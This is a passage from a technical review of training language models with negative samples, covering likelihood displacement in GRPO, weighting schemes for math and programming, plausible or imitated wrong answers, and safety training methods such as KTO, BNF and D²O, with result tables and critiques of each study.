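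Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, but so did training on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. The drop therefore seems to come from the similarity between the paired responses, and not just from the penalty on refusals. It did not require text from another model, since each model had written its own responses, although training then reused them as a fixed dataset.

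### Wrong answers that share steps with right ones

Many pairs of correct and incorrect math solutions are similar, because a wrong solution may be right until its last line. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for displacement in GRPO, which samples answers from a recent version of the model.

Researchers generated eight answers per question and kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers, and then reset the model. For many questions this log-probability barely rose, and for some it fell. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they set the negative advantages to zero, many of the weakest gains became several times larger.

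The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30, and the right answer is 9. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when picking the odd ones, and arrives at 8. GRPO penalizes the correct steps along with the mistake.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token of a wrong answer by how much penalizing it would hold down the probability of the right answers. The score combines similarity in hidden embeddings with similarity in the model's prediction errors. Training then reduces or removes the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In the single-update test, this consistently increased the right answers' probability gains, while sparing the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

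The effect on accuracy is less certain. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks after training on MATH.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR has the highest average in every row, but the average weights small and large benchmarks equally. The 3B model's gain comes almost entirely from solving about six more problems in the two smallest sets, while its scores on MATH500 and the Olympiad set fell. The evidence that NTHR protects the probability of correct answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves models' mathematics.

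A larger gain in the likelihood of right answers doesn't necessarily make a model better. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training without negative samples averaged 39.8%, 1.3 points less than GRPO, although it generally raised that likelihood more. Some right answers gained more with the penalties on negative samples than without them. The likelihood test uses the same right answers that the update rewards, so it partly measures how well the model memorizes them.

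### Displacement in search agents

The effect can become severe when answers involve several steps. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied search agents trained with GRPO. The likelihood of correct responses stagnated at first, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. It then dropped sharply before training collapsed.

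By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so training was penalizing good searches for later mistakes. In single-update tests between steps 120 and 140, correct responses lost likelihood on more than half of the questions. Deng and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which lower confidence in responses strengthens the interference from penalties, which lowers confidence further.

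The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty only when the likelihood of a search or answer falls, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and improved average results over plain GRPO, with relative gains of 45.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Since plain GRPO was unstable, these gains mostly come from avoiding the collapse.

This breakdown looks different from squeezing because entropy rose sharply before the collapse, so the models were spreading their probability over more tokens instead of concentrating it on a few. Good responses can evidently lose probability through either process.

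### When good alternatives gain

The optimistic and pessimistic accounts start from the same equation. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that divides nearly all its probability among a few leading tokens, and proves that penalizing one of them mostly shifts probability to the others. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the largest alternative gains most while less common valid ones are starved of probability. Both are correct about softmax, but they assume different starting distributions. If the leading alternatives are all good, either result is acceptable for accuracy, though the second reduces diversity. *SPS* (2026) attributes a loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to this squeezing of probability into the largest alternative.

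*Anchored Policy Optimization* goes further and predicts an irreversible collapse. But its own formula multiplies each change by the probability of the error, so the push shrinks as the error becomes less likely. The same happens on average with fresh samples.

In the filler example, fresh sampling would move the probabilities along the same path on average, but more and more slowly. Reaching the state that training on stored data reaches after 200 steps would take about 2,400 steps, and reaching the 400-step state would take about 50,000. A second advantage of fresh sampling, which may matter more, is that the filler appears among the new samples as it becomes common, so the scorer can penalize it too. A fixed dataset may contain no examples of the response whose probability is growing.

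Fresh samples also tend to be probable, and penalizing a probable response raises the probability of more of its alternatives. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Penalizing the 0.6 response makes the 0.3 response more probable, but penalizing the 0.1 response makes it less probable. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that negative-only training preserved diversity, although their models also had good alternatives to begin with.

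The conditions under which good responses tend to gain or lose are therefore fairly clear.

| Condition | Good responses tend to gain | Good responses tend to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading alternative | A good response | Filler or another mistake |
| Probability of the penalized response | High | Already low |
| Samples | Fresh | Old and reused |
| Hidden embeddings of good and bad responses | Distinct | Similar |

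The GRPO experiments show that fresh sampling does not help with the last condition. A model's own wrong answers may resemble its right ones more closely than another model's wrong answers would.

### A measurement to separate the explanations

Each existing experiment measured only part of the process. Entropy and Pass@k, for example, show the result of many updates but not which responses gained probability in each one.

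A more informative test would apply a single penalty to a copy of the model and record the probabilities, before and after, of the penalized token, its most probable alternative, and the tokens that begin correct continuations absent from the training batch. The softmax rule predicts from the initial probabilities how each would change if every logit could move independently. If the correct continuations lose about as much as predicted, squeezing is enough to explain the loss. If they lose more, and the excess grows with the similarity of the hidden embeddings, the shared parameters are responsible. Running the test on both fresh and old samples from the same starting model would show how much the effect depends on the age of the samples.

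## Whether bad samples teach what good samples cannot

Penalizing bad samples is worth the risk only if they carry information that good samples lack. A wrong solution can show where the reasoning failed, and wrong solutions are the only ones available for a problem the model never solves. Studies of mathematics and programming differ on how useful this information is, partly because the runs they compare usually differ in more than their use of bad samples.

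### Early evidence from 2024

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (2024) makes the best-known claim for negative samples. Setlur and colleagues had stronger models write practice problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on them. Further fine-tuning on the trained model's own correct solutions doubled the data efficiency of the same problems. Adding its incorrect solutions as negative samples improved performance about as much as using eight times as much synthetic data. If both gains are measured from the same baseline, the negative samples account for a factor of about four.

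The benefit depended on how the researchers built the negative samples. They estimated the value of each step by completing the solution several times from that point and counting the successes, instead of penalizing whole wrong solutions. If 60% of the completions succeed after the third step but only 10% after the fourth, the fourth step is probably the mistake, and training can contrast it with a better step from the same point. A set of correct solutions does not contain this information. But the extra completions take computation, so the eightfold gain is in data, not in total computation.

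*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) examined when a negative gradient helps preference training by comparing supervised, contrastive and reinforcement learning methods on small artificial problems and preference datasets. Methods that sampled from the current model or lowered the probability of rejected responses generally did better than likelihood training on fixed data. Both helped most when the best responses were improbable under the starting model. If the starting model already favors good responses, likelihood training may be enough. Likelihood training spreads probability across all the responses in its data, so it shifts probability slowly, whereas a negative gradient quickly removes it from specific responses.

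### Prompts on which every answer is wrong

The benefit of training on bad samples was much smaller in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, where positive-only training nearly matched GRPO. Much of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts with only wrong answers, the prompts where bad samples should matter most.

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, argue that many of these prompts are solvable and that the model failed on them by chance. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a Pass@1 of 26.5% but a Pass@256 of 81.3%. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, eight samples will all be wrong 43% of the time. (The preprint gives 19%, which is the figure for 16 samples.) Their method draws more samples for difficult prompts, and one version keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct answers. They report that training converged up to twice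 as fast as GRPO on the same total sampling budget.

More sampling can therefore supply the missing good samples for many difficult prompts. But about a fifth of the problems in this set remained unsolved after 256 attempts, and for those a penalty may be the only signal.

### The weight on successes and failures

Decugis and colleagues tried to separate the balance between rewards and penalties from the emphasis on easy or hard prompts, two effects that most comparisons mix. Suppose a share *p* of the answers to a prompt is right, and each right answer gets a weight of w⁺ and each wrong answer a weight of –w⁻. The total positive weight is then p · w⁺, and the total negative weight is (1 – p) · w⁻. Subtracting the mean reward makes both equal to p(1 – p).

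Their smaller model was Qwen2.5 7B, which they first fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it on 25,000 competitive programming problems, of which it initially solved about 30%. All runs used the same starting model, problems and PPO clipping. Generation and training ran asynchronously, so the samples came from slightly older versions of the model. The table shows results in percent on 454 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

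| Weighting | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Penalties doubled | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Successes only, if exactly one answer in eight is right | 33.8 | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| Balanced, with more weight on hard prompts | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

The proposed method, FADE, emphasizes hard prompts at first and strengthens the penalties once the model's entropy falls below a target. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO at Pass@1 by only 1.1 points, which is within the reported variation.

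The positive-only run finished 3.6 points behind GRPO at Pass@1 and 1.4 at Pass@100. But it also ignored every group with two or more correct answers, so it learned almost entirely from hard prompts. Shifting weight toward hard prompts while keeping rewards and penalties balanced raised Pass@1 by 2.9 points and Pass@100 by 3.5, a comparably large effect.

These effects are difficult to separate because the average update on fresh samples depends on the two weights only through their sum. Since a fixed baseline does not change this average, the update is (w⁺ + w⁻) · ∇p for each prompt. The table gives the sum for prompts with different success rates, ignoring the noise from small groups.

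| Weighting | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only, weight +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures only, weight –1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean subtraction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean subtraction, penalties doubled | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Mean subtraction times (1 – p) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Successes only, if exactly one answer in eight is right | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.0000001 |

Doubling the penalties shifts the emphasis toward easy prompts, so that run's lower scores may have little to do with the negative samples themselves. The split between positive and negative samples can still matter through sampling noise, clipping and the age of the samples.

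Decugis and colleagues also give a formula for the change in entropy that includes a term proportional to the positive weight minus the negative weight. They interpret this term as showing that extra weight on successes speeds up the loss of entropy, but its sign implies the opposite. On fresh samples the term should not appear, because the average update does not depend on the split between positive and negative weight. In their experiments, runs with more weight on penalties kept entropy high, which is better evidence than the formula.

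Decugis and colleagues' analysis of the trained networks gives better evidence of what the bad samples taught. In penalty-heavy runs of the 7B model, about 90% of the change was in the output layer, which computes the logits, compared with less than 10% in balanced runs. Most of this change lay along a single direction, which suppressed tokens that do not belong in code, such as Chinese, Russian and Thai text. They explain that wrong answers differ so much from one another that their effects largely cancel, leaving only the effect of what they have in common. When they repeatedly moved the last four layers back toward their original values during training, the penalty-heavy run lost most of its gains, while GRPO benefited.

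In this case the model seems to have learned something crude from the heavy penalties that it could also have learned from correct programs. The change was much less concentrated in the output layer in the 32B model, where that layer accounted for about 4% of the change in a run with milder extra penalties.

### Plausible wrong answers

If most wrong answers have little in common, training on a more selective set of them might teach a model more. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, argue that training gains little from obvious mistakes and more from convincing ones. To generate convincing mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on a reversed reward. A properly formatted wrong answer earned 1 point plus bonuses based on how highly a reward model and a language model judge scored its reasoning. A correct answer earned only the judge's bonus,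 and a badly formatted one earned –1.

They used these wrong answers as the rejected responses in DPO and the target model's own correct answers as the preferred ones. The three target models had already been through GRPO on competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two sets of science questions, ARC and GPQA. (The preprint's own averages are lower because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

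| Training after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Training with plausible wrong answers worked better than training with ordinary ones on every model, but the gain over GRPO alone is at most 0.6 points. The abstract reports a gain of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but this figure matches the gap to a different baseline, which imitated wrong reasoning. Without the ARC benchmark, GRPO alone would be slightly ahead on the 7B model.

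The ablations are more informative. Di and colleagues applied DPO directly to the original 7B model, and the full method raised its average accuracy in mathematics from 33.3% to 34.5%. Without the reward model's score, which made the mistakes convincing, accuracy was 32.3%. It was only 27.0% when the generator no longer had to give wrong answers, because correct answers could then end up among the rejected ones. Mislabeled negative samples therefore lowered accuracy far more than good ones raised it.

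These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding of Razin and colleagues that training on pairs of similar responses can lower the probability of the preferred response. Their measure of similarity compares hidden embeddings, while a reward model scores apparent quality, so a wrong answer can be convincing without having embeddings similar to those of the right one.

The experiments show that the choice of negative samples matters. They do not show that the model learned anything from those samples that it could not have learned from the correct answers, because no run trained further on the correct answers alone.

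### Imitating wrong reasoning

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) question whether training should make bad samples less likely at all. They fine-tuned models to imitate wrong solutions, which amounts to giving bad samples a weight of +1, so the loss stays bounded below.

A teacher model, Qwen3-8B, wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems, and the researchers labeled each trace correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the answer key. They dropped traces over 8,192 tokens and kept about 3,600 of each kind. They then trained each student model on either the correct or the incorrect traces, for 20 epochs and with the same settings. The table shows accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks and three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

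| Student | Mathematics, right traces | Mathematics, wrong traces | General, right traces | General, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

In mathematics the results were mixed. On the general tests, the students that had imitated wrong traces were ahead by 12 points on average.

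One reason is that a wrong trace can consist mostly of sound reasoning. In an example from the training data, a graph shows the distance a car has covered over five hours. The model misreads the scale and arrives at 320 miles, then correctly divides by five to get 64 miles per hour. Tian and colleagues also argue that mistakes are more varied than correct solutions, which slows overfitting and keeps the student exploring. The students trained on wrong traces had about 36% higher entropy while reasoning, and a higher Pass@k on tests outside the training subject.

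However, many of the traces marked wrong may have been correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 errors in mathematics (71%) to the evaluation, either because the answer key was wrong or because the software misread a correct answer. The model's labels may themselves contain errors, but if they are roughly right, the experiment mostly compared two sets of correct solutions. Its result would then be stronger evidence that the filter was faulty than that training on mistakes helps.

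A second set of experiments used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Gemini classified only 23% of the errors there as caused by the evaluation. Wrong traces had a much smaller advantage outside the training subject than before, at 2.0 points on mathematics. On the general tests, which now covered the training subject, they were 2.4 points worse on average. These results fit the suspicion about the filter, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

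The right and wrong traces may also come from different questions, since a teacher makes more mistakes on hard questions and the researchers don't describe matching the traces by question. Overfitting explains only part of the gap. On MMLU, the 7B student trained on right mathematics traces scored 61.0% after both five and twenty epochs, while the student trained on wrong traces improved from 62.6% to 73.1%.

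Di and colleagues tested this approach on their three models after GRPO. Imitating wrong reasoning lowered the seven-benchmark average by 1.8, 0.3 and 1.3 points. Mathematics scores fell on all three models. The average of the two science tests rose by 1.2 points on the 3B model and 2.3 on Llama, but fell by 1.2 on the 7B model. These results weakly support the claim about generalization, and the gains are much smaller than 12 points.

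Imitating a wrong trace and penalizing a wrong step can both be useful. The signed objective gives the good and bad steps in a trace the same weight, a weakness that both Tian and colleagues' example and Setlur and colleagues' step-by-step method point to.

### What explains the disagreement

The table compares the studies by their closest test of whether bad samples add anything.

| Study | Model and task | Source of bad samples | Compared with | Effect of using bad samples |
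|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama 2 7B; mathematics | The learner's own mistakes, scored by step | Positive-only training | Like eight times the data |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Artificial problems and preference data | Rejected responses, old or fresh | Likelihood training | Better, mainly when the best responses start out improbable |
| *A Minimalist Approach* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.2-3B; mathematics | Fresh samples | Positive-only training with clipping | +0.2 and +0.8 points |
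| Decugis and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B; programming | Slightly old samples | Positive-only training focused on hard prompts | +3.6 points at Pass@1, +1.4 at Pass@100 |
| Di and colleagues | Three models after GRPO; mathematics and science | A generator of plausible mistakes | No further training | +0.3 to +0.6 points |
| Tian and colleagues | Five models; mathematics | A teacher's mistakes, imitated | Imitation of right traces | –4.5 to +2.1 points in mathematics, +9.9 to +14.8 on general tests |

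The age of the data explains some of the differences between results. The calculation above applies to fresh samples, so a small gap like the one in *A Minimalist Approach* is expected. On fixed datasets, TOPR and RIFT both performed much better than positive-only training.

The advantage of training on mistakes also depends on the number of attempts per problem. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training only on mistakes had its largest advantage over training only on successes at 256 attempts, which a comparison of average accuracy would miss. But penalties do not always protect diversity. Decugis and colleagues trained a 7B model with doubled penalties and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its Pass@1 was 43.1%, compared with 37.9% for GRPO, while its Pass@100 was 79.2%, compared with 81.4% for GRPO. The Pass@100 difference is less than one problem, but Pass@100 also fell on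 the programming benchmark.

The model's initial success rate also matters. When a model solves few problems, each correct answer is more useful for training, which may be why extra weight on hard prompts helped the 7B programming model. The same weighting did not clearly help the 32B model, which started with a success rate of about 50%.

Most of the recent evidence comes from Qwen models, and the Llama results differ in places. In *A Minimalist Approach*, REINFORCE trailed the positive-only method by more on Llama than on Qwen. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, training Llama to imitate correct traces lowered its MMLU score from 66.5% to 42.0%. A drop that large after about 3,600 examples may mean the model stopped giving multiple-choice answers in the expected format, which would exaggerate the benefit of the incorrect traces.

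Researchers also tend to tune the method they propose more carefully than the baselines. Decugis and colleagues tried several settings for their own weightings and evaluated each run once its results had leveled off, after 20,000 steps for GRPO and 50,000 for the version with more weight on hard prompts. This compares final quality fairly, but not quality for a given amount of computation. RIFT's positive-only baseline had a different learning rate from RIFT itself, and positive-only training has rarely had its own search over learning rates and prompt weights. Some of the reported gains from negative samples therefore probably reflect a weak baseline.

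## Whether negative signal makes models safer or less safe

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so the training weight on that answer usually has the right sign. Whether a reply is harmless or helpful is a matter of judgment, so developers rely on human raters or learned models. These disagree and make mistakes, and a mistake near the cut-off can turn a reward into a penalty. In some experiments, training on harmful responses as negative samples has made models less harmful, but most of these experiments also used examples of good behavior, and few show how much the penalty itself contributed.

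### What a 10% labeling error does

Suppose a dataset contains 500 safe and 500 harmful responses, and one label in ten is wrong in each group. If responses labeled safe get a weight of +1 and those labeled harmful get –1, training reinforces 450 safe responses and 50 harmful ones, and penalizes 450 harmful responses and 50 safe ones.

The two kinds of error act differently over time. In the table, each mislabeled response has a single alternative, and the two start out equally probable. Each response has its own logit, and the learning rate is 0.1. The push is the size of the gradient on the mislabeled response's logit.

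| Steps | Harmful response, weight +1: probability | Push | Safe response, weight –1: probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.005 | about 10⁻⁸⁶ | 1.00 |

By step 100 the model has learned the harmful response, and training barely pushes it up any further. The model no longer gives the safe response, but training still pushes it down at full strength and will do so for as long as the sample is reused. In a real network, this also pushes down similar safe responses.

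Meanwhile, the correct labels compensate less for the mistaken ones. At the start, the 450 pushes in favor of safe responses outweigh the 50 pushes against them by nine to one. After 100 steps, the correct pushes add up to about 24 and the mistaken ones to 50. With TOPR's taper, the mistaken pushes would add up to only about 3, so the ratio would still be roughly eight to one. Discarding all negative samples would remove the mistaken pushes, but the model would still learn the 50 harmful responses.

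A false negative is not always the worse mistake. A model that learns to give instructions for making a poison can do more damage than one that loses a single safe reply, because the second model usually has other safe replies left. False negatives are more likely to reduce a model's helpfulness than its safety.

Random errors also cancel to some extent. If the same kind of safe reply appears many times and a tenth of the labels are wrong, its average weight is still +0.8. But if raters systematically mark every reply that mentions a drug dose as harmful, the errors do not cancel, and training consistently penalizes sound medical advice that mentions a dose. Fresh sampling does not correct these errors, because the same raters or model judge the new replies.

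### Pretraining on labeled text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of ways to use bad text. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The three goals were to avoid offensive text, avoid personal data such as names and phone numbers, and follow the style guide for Python code. Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of the training data.

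Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression use an exponential of the reward or advantage as the weight, so bad text gets a smaller but still positive weight. Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores. Unlikelihood training is the only one of the five methods that trains the model to make bad text less likely. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line and trains the model to imitate all the text. When the model is in use, it continues from the "good" marker.

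| Method | Undesirable output | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Lowest for offensive text and personal data | Close to ordinary pretraining on language tests, lower on code |
| Filtering | Lowest for code style, otherwise second lowest | Largest departure from a stronger model's predictions on personal data and code style |
| Unlikelihood training | Much lower for offensive text, slightly lower for the other two | Very low reading accuracy after training against offensive text, and the lowest scores on code |
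| Reward- and advantage-weighted regression | Slightly lower | Substantially lower |

The models' samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training also did better when it ran throughout pretraining than when it came only at the end. On personal data, the score was 0.0013 when it ran throughout and 0.0018 when it covered only the second half.

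Korbak and colleagues then ran ten rounds in which another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output. Unlikelihood training produced the most robust model on offensive text, by a wide margin, and the least robust one on personal data. The prompts kept getting more effective under every method, with no sign of leveling off.

Conditional training gives all text a weight of +1, and its success shows that bad text can be useful without being penalized. The method also tolerates safe sentences mislabeled "bad" well, because they only teach the model that such sentences can follow the "bad" marker, but a harmful sentence mislabeled "good" still does its usual damage.

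The experiment is less informative about the sign of the weight, because the two runs differed in their good text as well as in how they treated the bad text. Filtering removed whole documents and repeated the remaining ones, whereas unlikelihood training penalized individual sentences in the full dataset.

### Losses that fade in both directions

Later methods apply penalties during fine-tuning and limit them. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for feedback that marks single responses as desirable or undesirable. Let *r* be log(π/π_ref), the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, and let z₀ be an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. The loss on an undesirable response is

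λ · σ(β(r – z₀)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(–u)), λ is the weight of the example and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The curve is S-shaped and stays between 0 and λ. Desirable responses get its mirror image.

KTO's push on a response is strongest when *r* equals z₀ and fades as *r* moves away in either direction, whereas NPO's penalty fades only as the response becomes less probable. KTO's weaker penalty on responses that become more probable matters for mislabeled data. If a safe reply is labeled "undesirable", training on similar, correctly labeled replies may still raise its probability, which weakens the mistaken penalty. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that training may also neglect correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn. In safety training, one of those could be a harmful reply that the rest of the data happens to encourage.

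The push on a bad response fades gradually. With a β of 0.1 and a z₀ of zero, it falls to a third of its maximum only when *r* reaches –23. For a 200-token response, that means each token has lost about 11% of its probability.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how the shape of the loss affects a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

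| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, push fades only as training succeeds | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |
| KTO, push never fades | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 |
| KTO, half the weight on desirable responses | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 |

If the push never fades, the gradient equals that of the signed objective with weights of +1 and –1. Performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed in the run without fading, perhaps partly because the answers no longer had the expected format. MMLU scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage. The run in which the push faded in only one direction also did much worse than KTO, which is consistent with the argument about mislabeled data. But both changes affected desirable and undesirable responses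 alike, so these runs do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

KTO also worked with few good examples. On Llama-7B, it still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. They compensated by raising the weight of the remaining ones to 13.33, which kept the total weight of the good examples about a third above that of the bad ones.

For tasks such as preventing toxicity, they suggest the opposite balance, with more total weight on undesirable responses, but they did not test this on safety data. This balance could hurt performance on other tasks, since halving the weight of desirable responses lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points (last row of the table). The study also has no separate measure of safety, because GPT-4 judged helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together.

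*As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar shape for individual tokens. Its loss is called bidirectional negative feedback (BNF), with "negative feedback" in the engineering sense of a process that limits itself. The push on a token's logit is strongest at the token's original probability and falls linearly toward zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. For a token that starts at 0.5, the push is 0.5 at first, 0.05 when the probability has fallen to 0.05, and 0.1 when it has risen to 0.9.

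For bad responses, this is nearly TOPR's taper applied token by token. Unlike TOPR, BNF applies the same curve to good responses, so a good token that has lost probability gets only a weak push back up.

Mao and colleagues compared BNF with other methods on models that were already instruction-trained. Arena-Hard measures helpfulness as a length-adjusted win rate on 500 user questions. The reasoning column shows the average result on two mathematics tests, a code test and a version of MMLU. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

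| Method | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: reasoning | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 37.6 | 36.0 | 27.4 |
| KTO | 45.4 | 47.9 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 30.4 |

BNF achieved most of the gain in helpfulness with a small loss in reasoning. It preserved reasoning much better than DPO on Llama, but about equally well on Mistral. When trained on one good or bad response per prompt instead of a pair, the Llama model still reached 49.3% on Arena-Hard, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.1%. None of these tests covers harmful requests, so the results concern the side effects of penalties more than safety.

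### Harmful replies as the only human labels

The most direct safety results come from Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Negating Negatives* that human labels are more reliable for bad replies than for good ones. In the datasets they examined, many of the replies raters preferred were toxic, and preferred replies were only slightly less harmful than rejected ones. When a rater has to choose between two harmful replies, the chosen one is labeled "good" even though it is harmful.

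Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), therefore uses only the rejected replies from the human data. The model supplies the other side of the comparison by writing its own replies, under instructions that include moral guidance. The loss is

–log σ((β/K) · Σ log[π(yᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ)] – α · log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where the sum runs over *K* generated replies, y⁻ is the harmful one, and α and β set the strength of the two parts. It falls as the generated replies become more probable relative to the harmful one, and it cannot fall below zero. The main runs used 11 generated replies per prompt. If one of them is harmful, it supplies only an eleventh of the upward push.

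Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts. Separate reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness.

| Training | Good examples | Harmful examples | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.36 | –11.86 | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Human-preferred | None | –0.35 | –12.18 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning | Generated | None | –1.44 | –13.53 | 27.0 |
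| Gradient ascent | None | Human-labeled | 1.21 | –12.01 | 38.6 |
| D²O without generated replies | None | Human-labeled | –0.91 | –13.49 | Not reported |
| DPO | Generated | Human-labeled | –2.97 | –11.88 | 38.6 |
| D²O | Generated | Human-labeled | –4.27 | –13.17 | 38.7 |

D²O produced the least harmful model, but the model lost some helpfulness. Human evaluators, who rated replies to 200 prompts, found it the most harmless too. D²O also beat a DPO run on the full human dataset, which used 23 times as many human labels and scored –3.16.

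Without the generated replies, the D²O loss reduces to a tapered penalty of the NPO type. Training with that penalty alone made the model less harmful, but also less helpful, than training it to imitate the human-preferred replies. Duan and colleagues describe the gradient-ascent run as catastrophic unlearning, but its scores are almost the same as the untrained model's, so the run seems to have changed little.

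Describing D²O as alignment from negative samples is only partly accurate. When the researchers removed the special instructions for generating replies, harmfulness rose from –4.27 to 1.09, close to the original model. The human labels had not changed, so most of the improvement depended on contrasting the harmful replies with good ones. In a test on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, using better generated replies as positive examples lowered harmfulness only from –15.13 to –15.35 but raised helpfulness from –2.16 to 0.78. Once the generated replies were reasonably safe, improving them further mainly made the model more helpful.

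The claim about label quality is also incomplete, because Duan and colleagues measured noise in the positive labels but acknowledge that they did not analyze it in the negative ones.

### Refusals, over-refusal and later fine-tuning

The desired reply to a dangerous request is usually a refusal. Imitation can teach a model to refuse directly, but a penalty on harmful replies cannot. For this reason, *DualOptim+* (2026) excludes from its safety tests any unlearning method that lacks a target reply. It fine-tunes on 2,000 safety instructions mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones.

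*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) describes an extreme case of a missing target, though in an image generator, not a language model. Training with only a negative reward made nudity very rare, but it did so because the model produced blurred images without structure that matched neither safe nor unsafe prompts. The model scored 167 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. Counting only unsafe outputs would have made the training look successful.

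*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that mistakes are easier to specify than good behavior, so a model can learn what to avoid and rely on its pretraining for the rest. It cites NPO, D²O, and the negative-only mathematics runs by Zhu and colleagues as evidence. But these methods often depended on good alternatives already in the model or on good examples in training. Chat models can also fall back on the wrong behavior. When Razin and colleagues penalized one refusal relative to another, the models began to comply.

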